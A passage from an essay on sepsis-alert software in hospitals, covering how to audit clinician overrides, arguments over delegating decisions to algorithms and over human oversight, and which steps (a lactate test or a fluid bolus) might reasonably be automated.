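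Some refusals will be mistakes. Clinicians using TREWS were free to dismiss its alerts, and they dismissed hundreds of correct ones. A right to refuse would have helped Melissa Beebe, who was sure the alert was wrong, but it doesn't help a nurse who doesn't realize an alert is wrong.

### An audit that a hospital could run

A hospital can't choose among these remedies without knowing why its clinicians go wrong. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, points out that two equally accurate systems can have entirely different results depending on how clinicians use them. An audit therefore has to examine what staff did as well as how often the software was right.

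| Measure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Who refused, why, how long it took, and whether the refusal took effect | Almost no refusals, or refusals only by senior staff |
| Time from alert to order | The times of the alert, examination and order, and any orders before the alert | Orders before examinations, or no extra time for difficult cases |
| Outcomes of followed and rejected alerts | Final diagnosis, delayed treatment, fluid overload, unnecessary antibiotics | Harm concentrated in one group, such as dialysis patients |
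| Silent cases | Patients with sepsis who had a low score, no score or a late alert | Later treatment than before the hospital installed the software |

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 visits a year and its alert performs as the second version of Epic's did at Tufts. It would flag about 1,400 visits, 200 of them with sepsis, and miss another 130 patients with sepsis. If staff refused only 10% of the alerts, they would act on 1,260, including at least 1,060 false ones. That might be acceptable if they responded by examining the patient, but it would be alarming if they responded by giving two litres of fluid.

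To check whether staff refused the right alerts, which the override rate alone can't show, two clinicians could review a random sample of 300 alerts, of which about 43 would concern patients with sepsis. The reviewers should see each chart only up to the time of the alert, with the alert itself hidden, and write down what they would have done. They would then compare their answers with what happened. The reviewers will sometimes disagree, so the audit should report how often and allow "uncertain" as an answer.

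Comparing death rates between alerts that doctors followed and alerts they rejected would be misleading, as it was in the TREWS research, because doctors tend to confirm the obvious cases.

Sepsis cases that triggered no alert are harder to find, because a random sample of 400 visits without an alert would contain only about six patients with sepsis. The hospital should first search its records for unflagged patients who had several days of antibiotics and signs of organ failure, died, or went to intensive care unexpectedly. It should then check a smaller random sample to see whether the search missed many others. At 15 minutes a chart, reviewing 300 visits with alerts and 400 without would take one person 175 hours, or 350 hours in total if two people each reviewed every chart.

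Someone other than the team that bought the software should run the audit, and ward staff should see the results. If doctors sign orders before examining patients, the hospital can look at their workload. If nurses recognise false alarms but follow them anyway, the hospital should change the protocol.

### The case for delegating some steps openly

All these remedies assume that the clinician should keep the decision. The best argument against that assumption is that human review can make decisions worse. In the earlier worked example, the clinician who always deferred was right more often than one who switched in half of the disagreements. In Everett and colleagues' study of real doctors, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly more than the doctors who had its help, whether the doctor or the AI went first. The difference could be due to chance, but the doctors' review didn't measurably improve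 on the AI.

Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who worked on 302 of them. When software is that much better than doctors, a doctor who often overrules it will harm patients unless she has relevant information it lacks.

Review also takes time. If a patient in septic shock needs antibiotics at once, every minute the order waits for a signature adds to the risk. The reviewer may be busy with another patient, and some alerts are never answered. A rule that automatically starts a harmless first step would work equally well at any hour, because it wouldn't depend on a reviewer being free.

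The last argument for delegating the decision openly is that it is more honest. If a doctor approves 200 orders a shift and could not realistically refuse any of them, her signature misleads the patient about who decided. Open delegation would put the responsibility on the people who chose the rule, and they would have to defend it.

Hospitals already delegate some decisions openly. Micocci and colleagues describe experienced intensive care nurses adjusting vasopressors within limits that a doctor has prescribed. The doctor is accountable for the limits and the nurse for the adjustments, which the doctor does not approve individually. The nurse calls for help when the plan no longer suits the patient.

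### The case against

Software has only the patient's record, which may omit things a nurse adjusting a vasopressor can learn at the bedside, such as a dialysis catheter or what the patient's daughter said about his usual state of mind. Routine data can also be missing. In the German study, one doctor complained that values disappear as they pass between hospital computer systems, and others struggled to judge a recommendation because a blood test for infection was absent. A clinician can notice that a test is missing and order it.

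Unusual cases are another problem. The German system often recommended the same broad-spectrum antibiotic, mainly because that drug was by far the most common in its training data. One doctor called it "an absolute no-go" for a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. The system was an unfinished prototype, but the recommender that Sivaraman and colleagues tested seemed to do worse than doctors in complicated cases, even though it beat them on average. A hospital that delegated treatment because of a system's average performance would put those patients at risk.

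Automating treatment also makes consent harder. A patient who is awake can ask why he needs another litre of fluid, and refuse it. In an emergency, doctors often have to treat people who can't consent, but they can still ask the family about earlier wishes, or stop when they learn that the patient wanted comfort care only. If software orders a blood test, the patient can still refuse when the nurse comes to draw the blood, but if it starts a pump, he may not get the chance.

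Finally, delegation can leave no one in a position to notice that the software has failed. If a laboratory changes its units and every score falls, nurses who still assess patients independently may realise within a day that the alerts have stopped. Without those assessments, the failure might go unnoticed until an annual audit, which would be too late for many patients. Nurses also can't take over during an outage if they have lost the habit of looking for sepsis.

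### Is a human reviewer a safeguard or an alibi?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they ask people to do something the evidence suggests they can't. These policies create a false sense of security, because officials can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

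Before adopting an algorithm, Green wants institutions to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A hospital that followed this advice could not list "clinician review" as a safeguard until it had tested whether its clinicians caught the software's errors. Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should act alone.

Sterz and colleagues reply that both defenders and critics of oversight have been too vague about what makes it effective. They argue that a reviewer with real power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions can reduce risk, so the failures Green describes may come from jobs that lack these conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of a larger safety system, which several people or organisations may share. It also counts errors introduced by human intervention among the risks good oversight has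 to reduce.

The sepsis experiments support parts of both positions. Intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses, and physicians who received poor recommendations did much better than they would have by always following them. They had advantages over the officials Green describes: few cases, plenty of time and, in the simulated ward, a patient to examine. Even so, they often missed plausible errors, and authority and good intentions are not enough to work out the right dose of fluid.

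Green is therefore right that a hospital should have to prove its reviewers are effective. But the hospital need not always remove an ineffective reviewer, since it could give her more time or authority instead, as argued in the replies. When neither would help, removing her is safe only if the software's errors would do little harm without review.

### Three arrangements for a blood test and a fluid bolus

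Whether clinicians should keep the decision is clearer for single steps than for sepsis care as a whole. For example, an alert could lead to either a lactate test or a fluid bolus, which is a large volume given quickly.

| Arrangement | Lactate test | Fluid bolus | Who must answer for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A clinician decides whether to order it | A doctor examines the patient and chooses a volume | The clinician for her judgement, the hospital for her working conditions, the maker for faulty software |
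| Automatic unless vetoed | The alert places the order, and a nurse can cancel it | The infusion starts after a set time unless someone stops it | The hospital for the rule and any order nobody reviewed, the clinician for an obvious error she had the time and authority to stop |
| Fully automatic | The alert places an order that ward staff can't cancel | Software starts a pump | The hospital for choosing to delegate, the maker for faults, the clinician only if she ignores visible harm |

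The last column lists who should be accountable, which is not always the person a court would hold liable. Where it lists "the hospital", a named senior clinician should be accountable. That person should approve each automatic rule, receive the audit results and have the power to switch the rule off.

For the lactate test, the middle arrangement seems best. At the Tufts rates, an automatic order would test about 140 patients per 1,000 visits, 20 of whom would have sepsis. That is a lot of blood draws and laboratory work, but an unnecessary test rarely does serious harm, and a doctor still has to interpret the result. The nurse could cancel the order if the patient had just had the test, refused it or was receiving only comfort care, and removing that power would gain almost nothing.

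The hospital would also have to limit the automation to the blood test. Under SEP-1, a high enough lactate can make the 30 mL/kg fluid rule apply. If the result started the infusion automatically, the hospital would have delegated the decision to give fluid when it had only decided to delegate the test.

Systems should only advise on fluid, and clinicians should decide whether to give it. At the same rates, an automatic rule would give about two litres of fluid to each of 120 patients without sepsis for every 20 with it. Some patients who do have sepsis also benefit from less fluid. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which doctors tested whether each patient's circulation responded to fluid and gave boluses only if it did. An infusion triggered by an alert would skip that test. The patients in the trial who were treated this way received less fluid and needed organ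 support for a shorter time.

A veto is poor protection here because it fails when staff are busiest. If nobody reaches the patient within 15 minutes, the fluid bolus starts because nobody has examined him. That default is useful for a lactate test but dangerous for a bolus.

None of these studies compared the three arrangements directly, so this ranking is based on the likely harms. The ranking for fluid could change if a trial found that automatic boluses saved more patients than they injured. Until then, a hospital that can't get a doctor to the bedside quickly could authorise experienced nurses to examine the patient and give a small first dose, such as 250 mL, before calling for help. This would also save time, and the person making the decision would have seen the patient.
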